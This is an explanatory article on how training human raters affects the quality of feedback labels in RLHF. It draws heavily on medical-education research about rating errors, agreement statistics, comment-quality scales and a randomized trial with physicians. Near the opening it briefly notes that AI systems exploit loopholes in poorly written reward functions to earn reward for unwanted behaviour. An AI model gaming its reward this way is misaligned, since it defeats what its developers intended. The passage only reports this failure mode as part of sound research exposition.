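# Rater training and the quality of human feedback in reinforcement learning

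## What rater training is and which labels it is meant to improve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, especially chatbots, on people's judgements of what the systems produce. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer has to write a reward function in advance, which is a formula that scores whatever the system does. This is easy for chess, but nobody knows how to write one for "a good answer to a question". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how systems tend to exploit loopholes in a poor reward function and earn high reward for behaviour nobody wanted. RLHF replaces the formula with people, called raters, who score, compare or comment on the outputs. Rater training teaches them how to judge, either before the work starts or while it goes on.

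In a typical training run, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater records which is better. This record is called a preference label. Engineers collect thousands of these labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score any answer, including answers that no person has read. The language model, called the "policy" at this stage, generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards the kind of answer that scored well.

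Kaufmann and colleagues say one advantage of this division is that developers can test the reward model on its own. The division also means that raters' judgements reach the policy only through the reward model. If most raters favour a confident tone, the reward model will score confident-sounding answers higher, and the policy may end up sounding more confident than any rater wanted.

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how a person's values produce their choices, which is called a preference model. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

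$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When the two scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either response. The rater picks A about 73% of the time when A is one point ahead, and about 88% when A is two points ahead. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

Only the difference between the scores matters in this formula, so anything that raises both scores equally has no effect. The formula also uses the same r for every rater. If raters disagree, whether because they value different things or because some of them click at random, the reward model can only represent the disagreement as a smaller gap between the scores. For example, if the true gap is two points and a quarter of the labels are coin flips, A wins about 79% of the time instead of 88%, and the fitted gap shrinks to 1.3 points.

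### Comparisons, scores and comments

Kaufmann and colleagues list ten forms of human feedback, including corrections and advice on what to do next. Three of them matter most for chatbots: comparisons between two answers, scores on separate criteria, and written comments. Comparisons are the usual training data. The intuition behind them, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Raters often mark how much better the winner is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or on an eight-point scale, which has no middle and so forces a choice. But developers commonly reduce the label to a plain "A" or "B" before training the reward model.

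An invented example shows how the three differ. A user in Sydney asks whether Canberra is worth a day trip. Answer A is friendly and neatly laid out, suggests five stops and a place for lunch, and gives the drive time as one hour. Answer B, in three plain sentences, gives the drive time as about three hours each way, describes a day trip as possible but tiring, and recommends the National Gallery. One rater might judge answer A as follows.

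| Kind of feedback | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| Comparison | B is slightly better than A |
| Scores on criteria, 1 to 5 | Accuracy 2, coverage 4, clarity 5 |
| Written feedback | "The drive takes about three hours, not one, so five stops won't fit into a day. Correct the time and cut the plan to two stops. The choice of sights is good." |

The comparison holds the least information. Another rater could pick A because it names more sights, and the two labels would not show that one rater was thinking about facts and the other about coverage. The comparison is also purely relative, so, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer may itself be wrong, as long as it is less wrong than the other. The scores show where A failed. The comment shows which sentence failed and what to do about it. Specificity, meaning how far feedback names a concrete passage instead of a general impression, mainly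 makes sense as a measure of the comment.

### Training and the other ways to get better labels

Besides training raters, a project can try to improve its labels by writing clearer instructions, screening applicants with a test, or paying a bonus for careful work. It can also filter, discarding individual labels or all of a rater's labels after collection. Screening and filtering change whose labels reach the reward model, while training is supposed to change how the same person judges the same pair of answers.

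The medical literature separates these fairly cleanly. Kogan, Hatala and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for doctors who watch trainees at work, treat it as one task to choose observers with the right clinical skills, as another to choose a form with evidence behind it, and as a third to train the observers. They also warn against assuming that the right form makes training unnecessary. Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching raters to see*, put the same warning more memorably: "a rubric does not do the seeing for you". (A rubric is a list of criteria with a description of each level.)

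Labelling projects mix training with other ways of improving labels. In the commercial contracts that Lambert describes, the buyer and the vendor first agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases. The labels then arrive in weekly batches. The first weeks serve partly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. If the labels look better by week five, the raters may have learned something, but somebody may also have rewritten the instructions, or the bad batches may have been discarded. Filtering is especially misleading because dropping the raters who disagree with the majority raises agreement even if nobody has learned anything. To measure the effect of training alone, a researcher has to recruit one pool of people, give them all the same form and the same pay, train a random half, and keep every label.

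The distinction between training and instructions is not sharp. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, count familiarizing raters with the rating form as a kind of training. By that standard, a project that walks its workers through the guidelines has already given them a little training.

### What goes wrong in a rating

Psychologists catalogued rating errors long before chatbots existed. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) trace this work back to a 1920 study of halo, the tendency to think of someone as generally good or generally inferior, which makes ratings of supposedly separate qualities rise and fall together. A rater who gives the Canberra answer a 5 for accuracy because they like its layout is showing halo. Leniency means rating higher than the performance deserves, and severity means rating lower. Central tendency is reluctance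 to use the ends of the scale, so that every answer gets a 3. Saal and colleagues distinguish central tendency from restriction of range, where scores bunch together at any point on the scale, including the top. For example, a rater who gives every answer a 4 or a 5 shows restriction of range but not central tendency, and these scores barely distinguish the answers.

Some of these errors matter less when raters compare two answers. Leniency raises the scores of both answers, so it cancels out, as it does in the Bradley-Terry formula. Halo error still affects the choice, since a rater impressed by the layout of answer A will pick A. Central tendency shows up as many ties and "slightly better" marks.

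The symptoms are also easy to misread. In the studies that Saal and colleagues reviewed, the most common sign of leniency was an average rating above the midpoint of the scale. That indicates leniency only if the average performer belongs at the midpoint, and employers select and train people to perform better than that. A strong chatbot may likewise deserve its run of 4s. A wrong driving time also makes an answer both less accurate and less useful, so some of what looks like halo reflects the answer's actual quality.

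Two other faults are harder to spot in a column of scores. A rater can miss what happened or forget it before filling in the form. Raters can also apply their own standards, so that two who saw the same thing give it a 2 and a 4.

### Four kinds of training

Woehr and Huffcutt sorted the existing programmes into four types in *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), a review of research on how managers rate employees. Most later work uses their scheme.

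Rater error training teaches raters to avoid halo, leniency and central tendency. The trainer defines each error and uses charts or worked numbers to show how it distorts a set of ratings. In some programmes the group then watches videos of fictitious employees and discusses how to avoid the errors. Advice against halo might be to look for both good and bad features and to put off forming an overall impression. For chatbot raters, the trainer could show each person a chart of their past scores, which might be all 4s and 5s, and then have them find one strength and one weakness in every answer before scoring it. The risk is that high or matching scores can also be accurate, so raters who learn to distrust them can stop giving them without judging any better. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*,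 cite earlier evidence that reducing these errors can make ratings less accurate.

Behavioural observation training is meant to reduce what raters miss or forget. Raters practise watching for particular behaviours and writing them down, sometimes counting how often each occurs, and judge them only later. Much of the skill is in separating what happened from what it seems to mean. Kogan and colleagues give the example of a trainee who delivers bad news standing up with crossed arms. The rater observes the crossed arms but only infers a lack of empathy, and that inference may be wrong. A chatbot rater has the text on the screen and doesn't need to remember it, but can easily skim the middle of a long answer or accept a plausible number without checking it. The equivalent exercise would be to underline every factual claim in the Canberra answer and look each one up before rating it.

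In performance dimension training, raters learn the separate criteria before they see any performance. The trainer defines each criterion and gives examples of behaviour that fits it, and sometimes the raters help to write or revise the form. For example, doctors might discuss which skills matter when counselling a patient about a new medicine. The training is meant to reduce halo and to broaden what raters notice, since untrained raters look at different things. Kogan and colleagues report that supervisors who had this training said they began to notice skills they had previously ignored. With chatbot answers, raters could practise assigning faults to criteria. They would count the mistaken one-hour drive against accuracy, however clearly the answer states it.

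Raters still need to agree on how bad the one-hour drive error is, and frame-of-reference training tries to achieve this by replacing their private standards with a shared one. Raters learn what each level on each criterion looks like, score sample performances, compare their scores with those of experts, and discuss the differences. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review of such programmes, describes a 90-minute version in which physicians scored four recorded examinations of differing quality and then discussed them as a group. For the Canberra answer, the trainer might reveal that the experts gave accuracy a 2, because an error that defeats the user's purpose caps the score at 2 whatever else the answer gets right. Raters who had given it a 4 because they saw the error as a small slip would have to defend their score or adopt the rule.

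Raters' private standards are hard to change, which is a reason for training to address them openly. Doctors, for example, often judge trainees against how they themselves would have handled the patient. *Workplace-based assessment*, a study of raters' own theories of performance, suggests that training often disappoints because it teaches the rating form and ignores those theories. One objection to replacing private standards is that the shared standard may be worse than some of them. Kogan and colleagues allow that an observer's idiosyncrasies can rest on good clinical evidence. Chatbot ratings raise a further concern, because the labels may be meant to record what people want, and a rater trained to cap the score at 2 is reporting the trainer's preference instead.

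The four types overlap in practice, and frame-of-reference sessions usually include much performance dimension training. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues combined those two when they compared the types. They had 85 psychology students rate an office worker in a scripted video before training, a few days later, and again after a month. They measured how far each student's ratings of the worker's tasks were from the consensus of three experts on a nine-point scale. In the group trained on dimensions and standards, the average distance fell from 0.6 before training to 0.2 at the last rating. The group trained on rating errors scored 7.7 out of 10 on a quiz about those errors, compared with 4.0 for untrained students, but their ratings came no closer to the experts' (0.7 before training, 0.8 a month later). Observation training had no detectable effect. Every group, including the untrained one,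 got better at recalling events from a short film, probably because they all watched the same film three times.

The groups had 15 to 19 students each, assigned by availability rather than at random. Training lasted from two to thirteen hours depending on the group, so the type and amount of training varied together. Still, the ordering fits the wider literature, in which frame-of-reference training has the best record for accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) confirmed this with over four times as many studies as the 1994 review.

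### Why much of the evidence comes from medicine

Research on managers is mostly about the scores they give. Medical supervisors have to give both scores and comments on the same performance, and Kogan and colleagues advise them never to give scores alone, because comments show the reasoning behind a score and what the trainee should change. The performances supervisors judge are also complicated in roughly the way a chatbot's answer is, since a consultation can be warm and well organized but contain one dangerous mistake.

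Medical schools have also tested whether training improves physicians' ratings. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies up to January 2020 that compared trained physicians with untrained ones, or the same physicians before and after training. Ten were randomized. Most used videotaped encounters so that every rater judged the same thing. Collecting both scores and comments can reveal effects that either alone would miss. In one of the trials, eight surgeons judged a video of a knot being tied. Those who had watched a film on rating errors agreed with one another no better than the rest, but their comments were more specific. This result is at most suggestive because the trial was so small.

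Medical supervisors judge one trainee against a scale and are rarely asked which of two trainees did better, while chatbot raters in RLHF are most often asked which of two responses is better. The medical trials therefore apply directly to scores and written comments, but only by analogy to preference labels.

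## How the quality of ratings and written feedback is measured

Preference labels are the easiest kind of feedback to check, because two raters either picked the same answer or they didn't. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which they matched, including matches that happened by chance. Two raters who were both guessing would pick the same answer in about half the pairs, so 70% agreement is only 20 percentage points better than chance.

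Cohen's kappa removes the matches that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if they chose independently but each kept their own overall rate of picking the first answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of chatbot answers, and each rater picks the first answer half the time. Chance agreement is then 0.5. Before training they agree on 70 pairs, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. After training they judge another 100 pairs, again each picking the first answer half the time, and agree on 80, so kappa rises to 0.6. This increase could still be luck, because with only 100 pairs each time, the 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement runs from about −2 to +22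 percentage points.

Kappa depends heavily on how evenly the raters' choices are split. If both raters pick the first answer 90% of the time, chance alone gives 82% agreement, and raters who agree on 80% of pairs have a kappa of −0.11. In *Quality of Narratives in Assessment* (Chakroun, Dion and colleagues, 2023), two team members applied a checklist to written assessments of medical students. In the first 150 texts, one found the language clear in 97.3% and the other in 99.3%. Ticking boxes at random at those rates would have produced 96.7% agreement. Their actual agreement on clear language was at most 97.3%, the highest for any item in that batch. It is therefore almost no evidence of whether the two could recognize unclear language, because they rarely reported any.

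### Measures for scores

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. On an ordered scale that throws away information. Quadratic weighted kappa instead penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference observed}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

For example, one rater gives five answers the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives the same answers 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. They match on one answer in five, which is the rate expected by chance, so plain kappa is 0. But their scores are never more than a point apart. The average squared difference is 0.8, compared with 4 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8.

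The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, rather than from differences between raters or random noise. It suits numerical scores from two or more raters, and it has several versions that give different values for the same data. If one rater gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a more lenient rater gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ICC for consistency is 1, because both put the answers in the same order with the same gaps, while the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77. Absolute agreement is the right measure if different raters will score different answers, because an answer's score then depends on which rater scores it.

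Researchers also report the ICC either for a single rater or for the average of several, and the second figure is always more flattering when raters agree at all. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

so three raters with a mediocre 0.4 each produce an average with a reliability of 0.67. The ICC also falls when the items are all alike, even if the raters are as careful as before, because there is less real variation to detect.

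Like weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It is more flexible because it works with any number of raters, with categories, ranks or numbers, and with missing ratings. This makes it convenient for labelling projects in which each rater sees a different part of the data.

Raters can also disagree with themselves. A project can measure this by giving a rater the same pair of answers again some days later and computing kappa between the two judgements. The answers should appear in the opposite order the second time, because otherwise a rater who always picks the left-hand answer will look perfectly consistent.

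| Data | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters choosing A or B, or sorting into categories | Cohen's kappa, with percentage agreement beside it |
| Two raters using an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| Two or more raters giving numerical scores to the same items | Intraclass correlation |
| Many raters, each covering only some of the items | Krippendorff's alpha |
| One rater judging the same items twice | Kappa for choices, weighted kappa or ICC for scores |
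| Any rater, where a reference rating exists | Percentage correct for choices, average distance for scores |

The last row covers accuracy, which is measured against a reference rating, such as the expert consensus in Rosales Sánchez and colleagues' study of psychology students. For scores, the average distance from the reference shows how far off a rater is, and the average signed difference shows whether the rater tends to be lenient or severe. Conformity to an assumed preference model is different from accuracy, and researchers can measure it with cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns lower probability to the choices people made.

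### From agreement to accuracy

References are expensive, so it is tempting to infer accuracy from agreement. This is possible under strong assumptions. Suppose every pair has a right answer, both raters have the same probability p of finding it, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², and also when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Agreement is therefore

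$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

The 70% agreement before training implies an accuracy of about 0.82, and the 80% afterwards implies about 0.89. Of those 80 matching pairs, the raters would be right together on about 79 and wrong together on only one. (The equation has a second solution for each case, 0.18 and 0.11, for raters who are usually wrong. Agreement alone can't exclude it.)

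The calculation fails when raters share a mistake. Suppose 20 of the 100 pairs contain a confident false answer and a hesitant true one, and after training both raters always choose the confident answer. If they agree on those 20 pairs and on 60 of the other 80, their agreement is 80% and the formula again gives an accuracy of 0.89. Their actual accuracy is 68%, because they get about 85% of the other 80 pairs right and none of the 20. If their errors before training were independent, agreement has risen by ten points while accuracy has fallen by fourteen.

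Training can cause this failure, since a trainer who teaches everyone the same bad rule gives them the same errors. Hard pairs cause a milder version because raters tend to get the same ones wrong, which raises agreement above what independent errors would give and makes the formula overestimate accuracy. When the choice is between a warm answer and a brisk one, there may be no right answer, which would leave p undefined. Comparing raters with a reference can expose a shared mistake, provided the people who made the reference don't share it.

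### What the scales for written feedback count

Medical educators measure the quality of written feedback by having a second person, the scorer, grade each comment against a list of features. Matching comments against each other would not work, because two useful comments on the same answer may have no words in common.

One very simple measure scores only specificity. Pelgrim, Kramer and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of written narrative feedback and reflection*, sorted comments on consultations by trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands into three levels, according to whether a reader could tell which part of the consultation the comment was about, what went well or badly, and why. "Pleasant contact" was not specific, while "Physical examination" was moderately specific because it named only a part of the consultation. A comment needed little detail to count as specific, and a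 remark that the consultation could have finished more quickly was enough. On two batches of ten forms, pairs of scorers reached kappas of 0.67 and 0.77.

The Quality of Assessment for Learning score, or QuAL, adds advice. According to *The Quality of Assessment of Learning (Qual) Score*, its developers made it for the short comments that accompany supervisors' scores in the workplace. It has three items and a maximum of five points. To see how it works, take the Canberra answer that gave one hour for a three-hour drive and planned five stops, and two invented comments on it:

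- Vague: "Nice answer overall, but it could be better."
- Specific: "Five stops won't fit around six hours of driving. Correct the one-hour drive time and keep only lunch and the National Gallery."

| QuAL item | Possible points | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there sufficient evidence about the performance? | Yes 3, maybe 2, no 1, no comment 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Is there a suggestion for improvement? | Yes 1, no 0 | 0 | 1 |
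| Does the suggestion relate to the behaviour described? | Yes 1, no 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A vague comment gets one point just for being written, and a comment can score 3 on evidence alone, without giving any advice. The 2025 study *but Why?*, which examined 838 comments on trainee eye surgeons, counted scores of 3 or more as high quality. The median comment had 11 words, and 61.3% of comments met that threshold, but only 11.7% gave a reason for the evidence or the suggestion.

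QuAL also has trouble with praise. A comment that explains precisely why a good performance was good contains no suggestion, so it cannot score above 3. Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Development of and Preliminary Validity Evidence for the EFeCT Feedback Scoring Tool*, criticized QuAL for requiring a suggestion and built a scale that does without this requirement. EFeCT, the Evaluation of Feedback Captured Tool, has five yes-or-no items worth one point each:

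1. What did the learner do?
2. What was the context (enough for the learner to remember the occasion)?
3. How well did it go?
4. Which particular skill was good or needs work?
5. How was it done well, or how could it be done better?

A rater praising the other Canberra answer could write that it describes the day trip as tiring before recommending the gallery, so the user can decide whether to go at all. This comment earns the fifth point because it explains how the answer succeeded, even though it recommends no change.

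The Completed Clinical Evaluation Report Rating, or CCERR, is for longer reports at the end of a hospital placement. Dory, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Nudging clinical supervisors to provide better in-training assessment reports*, list its nine items, each of which a scorer marks from 1 (not at all) to 5 (exemplary):

1. The numerical ratings vary enough to show the trainee's relative strengths and weaknesses.
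2. The comments balance strengths with areas for improvement.
3. They describe how the trainee responded to feedback.
4. They justify the ratings.
5. They give specific examples of strengths.
6. They give specific examples of weaknesses.
7. They recommend concrete steps towards a higher level.
8. Their manner is supportive.
9. The report has enough detail for an outsider to understand the performance.

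Most of these would transfer to comments on chatbot answers. The third would not, unless the rater saw the model revise its answer.

Unlike these scales, the Narrative Evaluation Quality Instrument (NEQI) directly counts how many aspects of the performance a comment covers. Its three parts are the breadth of performance domains, the specificity of the comments and their usefulness to the trainee (Prong, Gurditta and colleagues, *Effects of a Faculty Educational Intervention to Improve Quality of Written Evaluations*). Each is scored from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 12. The domains counted in *A Long-term Faculty Development Initiative Improves Specificity and Usefulness of Narrative Evaluations* (Mooney, Powell and colleagues, 2022) include clinical reasoning, knowledge, presentation skills, professionalism and initiative. For a chatbot, they might be accuracy, coverage, clarity and tone.

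In *An innovative assessment tool for evaluating narrative feedback quality*, Jacobs, van Son and colleagues (2023) developed a 20-point rubric for comments that small groups of medical and biomedical students wrote about their courses. It gives up to six points for usability, two each for an opinion, an argument and a suggestion, and up to four for clear context and examples. It also gives up to two points each for the order of the elements, whether the course could apply the feedback the following year, whether the comment answers the question, its language, and its spelling and grammar. A request for an answer key that explains why answers are wrong, with references to the study material, scored 18 points, while "Give better and more in-depth lectures!!!" scored 4.

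| Scale | Breadth | Specificity | Advice on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAL, 0 to 5 | None | Evidence about the performance | Suggestion, and its link to the behaviour |
| CCERR, 9 to 45 | Balance of strengths and areas for improvement, in part | Examples of strengths, examples of weaknesses, overall detail | Concrete recommendations |
| NEQI, 0 to 12 | Performance domains | Specificity of comments | Usefulness to the trainee, in part |
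| EFeCT, 0 to 5 | None | What the learner did, context, the particular skill | How to do better, or how it went well |
| Student rubric, 0 to 20 | None | Context and examples, argument | Suggestion, applicability |

CCERR measures breadth only partly, because a report can balance one strength against one weakness within a single narrow skill. The other scales don't measure breadth, which matters for any study of training. The specific Canberra comment gets full marks on QuAL, but it covers only the plausibility of the plan and ignores the answer's tone and choice of sights. If training taught raters to cover those too, their QuAL scores wouldn't change.

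A total score can hide changes in individual items, even when the scale has the right items. Dory and colleagues redesigned a report form, moving the comment boxes to the top and adding prompts for recommendations. The CCERR item for concrete recommendations rose from 1.3 to 2.3, and the one for balance rose from 1.5 to 2.4. But the new form also replaced five-point ratings with checklists, so the item on variation in the ratings fell from 2.9 to 1.2. The total rose only from 18.0 to 18.9 out of 45, despite the substantial improvement in the comments.

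### Reliability and validity of the scales

A scale is of little use if its scorers can't agree, and their agreement can be measured with the same statistics used for raters. Woods, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Validity evidence for the Quality of Assessment for Learning score*, tested QuAL with 24 scorers from four Canadian emergency medicine programmes, who were residents, academic advisers and members of the committees that decide on residents' progress. The scorers worked in four groups on 52 real comments. The estimated reliability between any two scorers ranged from 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the group, and differences between the comments explained 42% to 75% of the variation in scores. Singh, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of clinical coaching teams*, cite a less favourable earlier result, in which three scorers were needed to reach a reliability of 0.79.

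The figures for CCERR and the student rubric are also high. Dory and colleagues report an ICC of 0.96 for the average of two scorers. Jacobs and colleagues report 0.894, although their two scorers were at least four points apart on 84 of 635 comments and settled those in a meeting. For the NEQI total, Mooney and colleagues found 0.79 and 0.81 in two sets of evaluations. When the developers first tested the NEQI, the figures for its separate parts were lower, from 0.65 for breadth to 0.73 for usefulness, so it is less suited to studying whether breadth changed.

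Ross and colleagues tested EFeCT in five sessions with three to six scorers each, including support staff and students from outside the health professions, and the ICC stayed between 0.89 and 0.94. Every session began with five practice comments and a discussion of the scores. In *Assessing the Quality of Narrative Feedback in Entrustable Professional Activities*, Lee, Dhami and colleagues (2025) used the published scale with three scorers. In a first trial of 22 comments, the ICC for the scorers' average was 0.67, equivalent to about 0.4 for a single scorer. After they discussed all 22 comments, it reached 0.96 on the next 24, but it fell back to 0.66 over the full sample of 748.

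The scorers may have started to disagree more again after the discussion. The sample is another possible cause, since 59% of the comments received full marks and an ICC tends to be lower when most items are alike. So many perfect scores also leave little room to detect an improvement. Either way, an ICC from a small batch scored just after a discussion is weak evidence of how well scorers will agree over the following months.

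Scorers can agree with one another without measuring the quality of feedback, so researchers usually test whether high-scoring comments seem useful to the people who need them. In the study by Woods and colleagues, QuAL scores correlated with perceived usefulness at 0.80 for residents, 0.75 for advisers and 0.68 for committee members, though the correlation for committee members in one of the four groups was only 0.26 and not significant. The same people gave both ratings in one sitting, so a halo effect may have inflated these correlations, since someone who has just rated a comment as useful will probably score its evidence generously.

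The evidence for the other scales is similar. Dory and colleagues note that CCERR scores tracked experts' opinions of the same reports in a study by the scale's developers. Ross and colleagues drew the EFeCT items from 89 published articles with the help of an expert panel, but gathered their evidence at one institution. For NEQI, Mooney and colleagues suggest a minimum standard of 7 but acknowledge that its educational importance is unknown. On the student rubric, third-year students averaged 13.1 points and first-year students 11.5, as expected after two more years of practice. Some of that difference could come from tidier writing, because order, language and spelling make up six of the 20 points. All this evidence concerns how comments look to readers, and a different study would be needed to test whether trainees who receive high-scoring comments go on to perform better.

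Scores on the scales vary with who writes the comments. Singh and colleagues found that differences between supervisors accounted for 26% of the variation in QuAL scores, and Pelgrim and colleagues found that some pairs of trainer and trainee wrote specific comments on nearly every form while others rarely did. In a study that compares trained volunteers with everyone else, the volunteers could therefore score higher because they already wrote better comments, rather than because of the training.

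### Specific comments that are wrong

A scorer can apply all of these scales without knowing whether a comment is true. Suppose a third comment on the Canberra answer wrongly says, "The drive takes thirty minutes, so a day leaves room for more than five stops. Correct the one-hour drive time and add the zoo and the war memorial." It cites evidence, makes a suggestion and ties the two together, so it earns 5 out of 5 on QuAL. It would do well on the other scales too, and a few sentences on tone and layout would make it broad as well.

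Such a comment may do more harm than a vague one. A model trained on "it could be better" has nothing specific to change, while a model that follows the third comment will make a bad plan worse. The scales' developers could more safely ignore whether comments were correct, since a supervising doctor usually knows more medicine than the trainee, but a crowd worker judging a chatbot's answer about tax law or drug doses may know less than the model.

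Accuracy needs a separate check by someone who knows the subject. *Quality of Narrative Feedback Generated by a Large Language Model* compares feedback from a language model with feedback from human experts in neurology teaching. Two neurology educators scored each piece on QuAL and EFeCT without knowing its source. A medical education consultant then reviewed the model's feedback for medical accuracy.

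A more demanding check for raters of chatbots would be to plant known errors in some of the answers. Suppose an answer contains five planted errors, and a rater correctly identifies three of them but also reports one that isn't there. Then 75% of the rater's criticisms are correct, and the rater has found 60% of the errors. Both measures are necessary because a cautious rater who mentions only the most obvious error would score 100% on the first and 20% on the second, while one who objects to every sentence would find all five errors but also report many that aren't there.

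## A randomized trial of training physicians to write better comments

A scale such as QuAL cannot detect a false comment, so a study that relies on it cannot show whether training made comments more accurate. In *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment Narrative*, Kogan, Dine and colleagues (2023) measured the accuracy of comments as well as their specificity. They note that earlier research on training raters for workplace assessment had not measured accuracy.

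In 2018 the researchers randomly assigned 94 physicians from several institutions to a training group or a control group. All worked in internal or family medicine and helped teach residents, who are qualified doctors learning a specialty. Each physician assessed ten videos of a resident seeing a patient. The training group then attended an in-person session, followed by online exercises that were spaced out over time and done on their own schedule. The programme combined performance dimension training with frame-of-reference training. At the end both groups assessed ten videos again. Seventy-seven physicians finished, 41 in the training group and 36 in the control group.

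The people in the videos followed scripts, so the researchers knew what each resident had done and how good the performance was meant to be. If a physician writes that the resident never asked about side effects, but she asks about them in the script, the comment is wrong. Hospital wards have no script, and a supervisor's comment is often the only record of what happened.

### Entrustment ratings

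Besides writing comments, the physicians gave each resident an entrustment rating, which judged how much supervision the resident needed on a four-point scale. The lowest level on such a scale might mean that a supervisor has to be in the room, and the highest that the resident can see patients alone. The ratings were prospective, meaning they concerned the supervision the resident should have in future. A retrospective rating would record how much help the supervisor had to give this time.

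Supervisors already make this kind of decision whenever they leave a resident alone with a patient, but few of them naturally think of a consultation as a 3 out of 5 for communication. *Entrustability Scales* (2016) proposes such scales to bring rating forms closer to the judgements supervisors actually make. It describes earlier remedies for unreliable ratings, including standardization and more objective tools, as largely ineffective. A chatbot project could similarly ask how much checking an answer needs before the user acts on it.

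The scripts fixed the right level for each resident, so the researchers could count correct ratings. This scoring is strict, since a physician who is one level too harsh on every video gets 0%, the same as one who is two levels off. Plain kappa likewise treats all disagreements alike. A physician who picked levels at random, with each equally likely, would be right 25% of the time.

### More observations, but no more accurate

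The groups compared as follows at the end of the trial. The accurate share is a calculation from the two rows above it.

| Measure at follow-up | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the comments as a whole | 2.76 | 2.31 |
| Accuracy of the comments as a whole | 2.37 | 2.06 |
| Accurate observations, average number | 6.14 | 4.33 |
| Inaccurate observations, average number | 3.53 | 2.41 |
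| Accurate share of all observations | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| "Overall" observations | 2.61 | 1.92 |
| Correct entrustment ratings | 58.1% | 49.7% |

Training led the physicians to make more observations, about 9.7 on average compared with 6.7 in the control group, and to write more specific comments. Every difference the researchers tested was statistically significant, and most had p-values below 0.001.

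But the additional observations were no more reliable than the rest, and there is no sign that training made a given observation more likely to be true. Trained physicians made 1.81 more accurate observations than the control group and 1.12 more inaccurate ones, so about 62% of the additional observations were accurate. More than a third of the observations in each group were wrong. The accurate share differed by 0.7 percentage points between the groups, but this gap means very little because the shares come from group averages, which a few physicians who wrote many observations could have pulled up or down.

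The row for "overall" observations evidently reports a net score, not a total, because its values equal accurate minus inaccurate observations in both groups (6.14 − 3.53 = 2.61 and 4.33 − 2.41 = 1.92). Physicians can raise this score without becoming more reliable. For example, a physician who makes four accurate observations and two inaccurate ones has a net score of 2, but writing twice as much at the same error rate would raise it to 4.

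A net score also gives equal weight to the harm of a false observation and the good of a true one. If a false observation instead does w times as much harm as a true one does good, the trained physicians' comments score 6.14 − 3.53w and the control group's score 4.33 − 2.41w. The scores are equal when w is about 1.6, and above that the control group's shorter comments are better, but by then both groups score only about 0.5. Because the error rates are nearly the same, the longer comments are better for almost any w at which the comments do more good than harm.

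The value of the additional comments depends on how they are used. If a second person checks each observation and deletes the false ones, the trained physicians provide about 42% more usable material, and the checker has about 43% more to read. If the comments go straight to a resident, or to a model that revises its answer to satisfy every criticism, the recipient gets the additional errors along with the additional insights.

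The planted-error test for chatbot raters uses the same two measures: the share of criticisms that are correct, which didn't improve in this trial, and the share of noticeable things that the rater found, which probably did. If each consultation contained, hypothetically, 12 things worth noting, the trained physicians would have found 51% of them and the control group 36%, assuming nobody counted the same thing twice. The relative improvement would be the same whatever the number of things worth noting. That looks like a gain in breadth, but a count wouldn't show whether a physician had made several observations about a single skill.

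Trained physicians scored higher for accuracy even though the share of their claims that were accurate was no higher. The accuracy score is a single holistic judgement of a whole comment, and a reader may well give a higher mark to a comment that gets six things right and three or four wrong than to one that gets four right and two wrong. A halo effect is another possible reason, since a detailed comment sounds more authoritative and the reader may mistake its specificity for accuracy. To measure how often its raters are wrong, a project should therefore count individual claims and not rely on an overall impression.

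### Inappropriate stringency

Kogan and colleagues conclude that training improved the comments but that "inappropriate stringency" reduced the benefit. The trained physicians had become too harsh, a rating error known as severity.

The numbers of accurate and inaccurate observations probably rose together because training gives people a list of things to look for. Suppose a physician learns that a good conversation about a new medicine covers its purpose, side effects, cost and what to do about a missed dose. She now notices when a resident leaves out side effects, which she might have missed before. The same lesson may also lead her to wrongly criticize a resident for not discussing cost with a patient who gets the medicine free.

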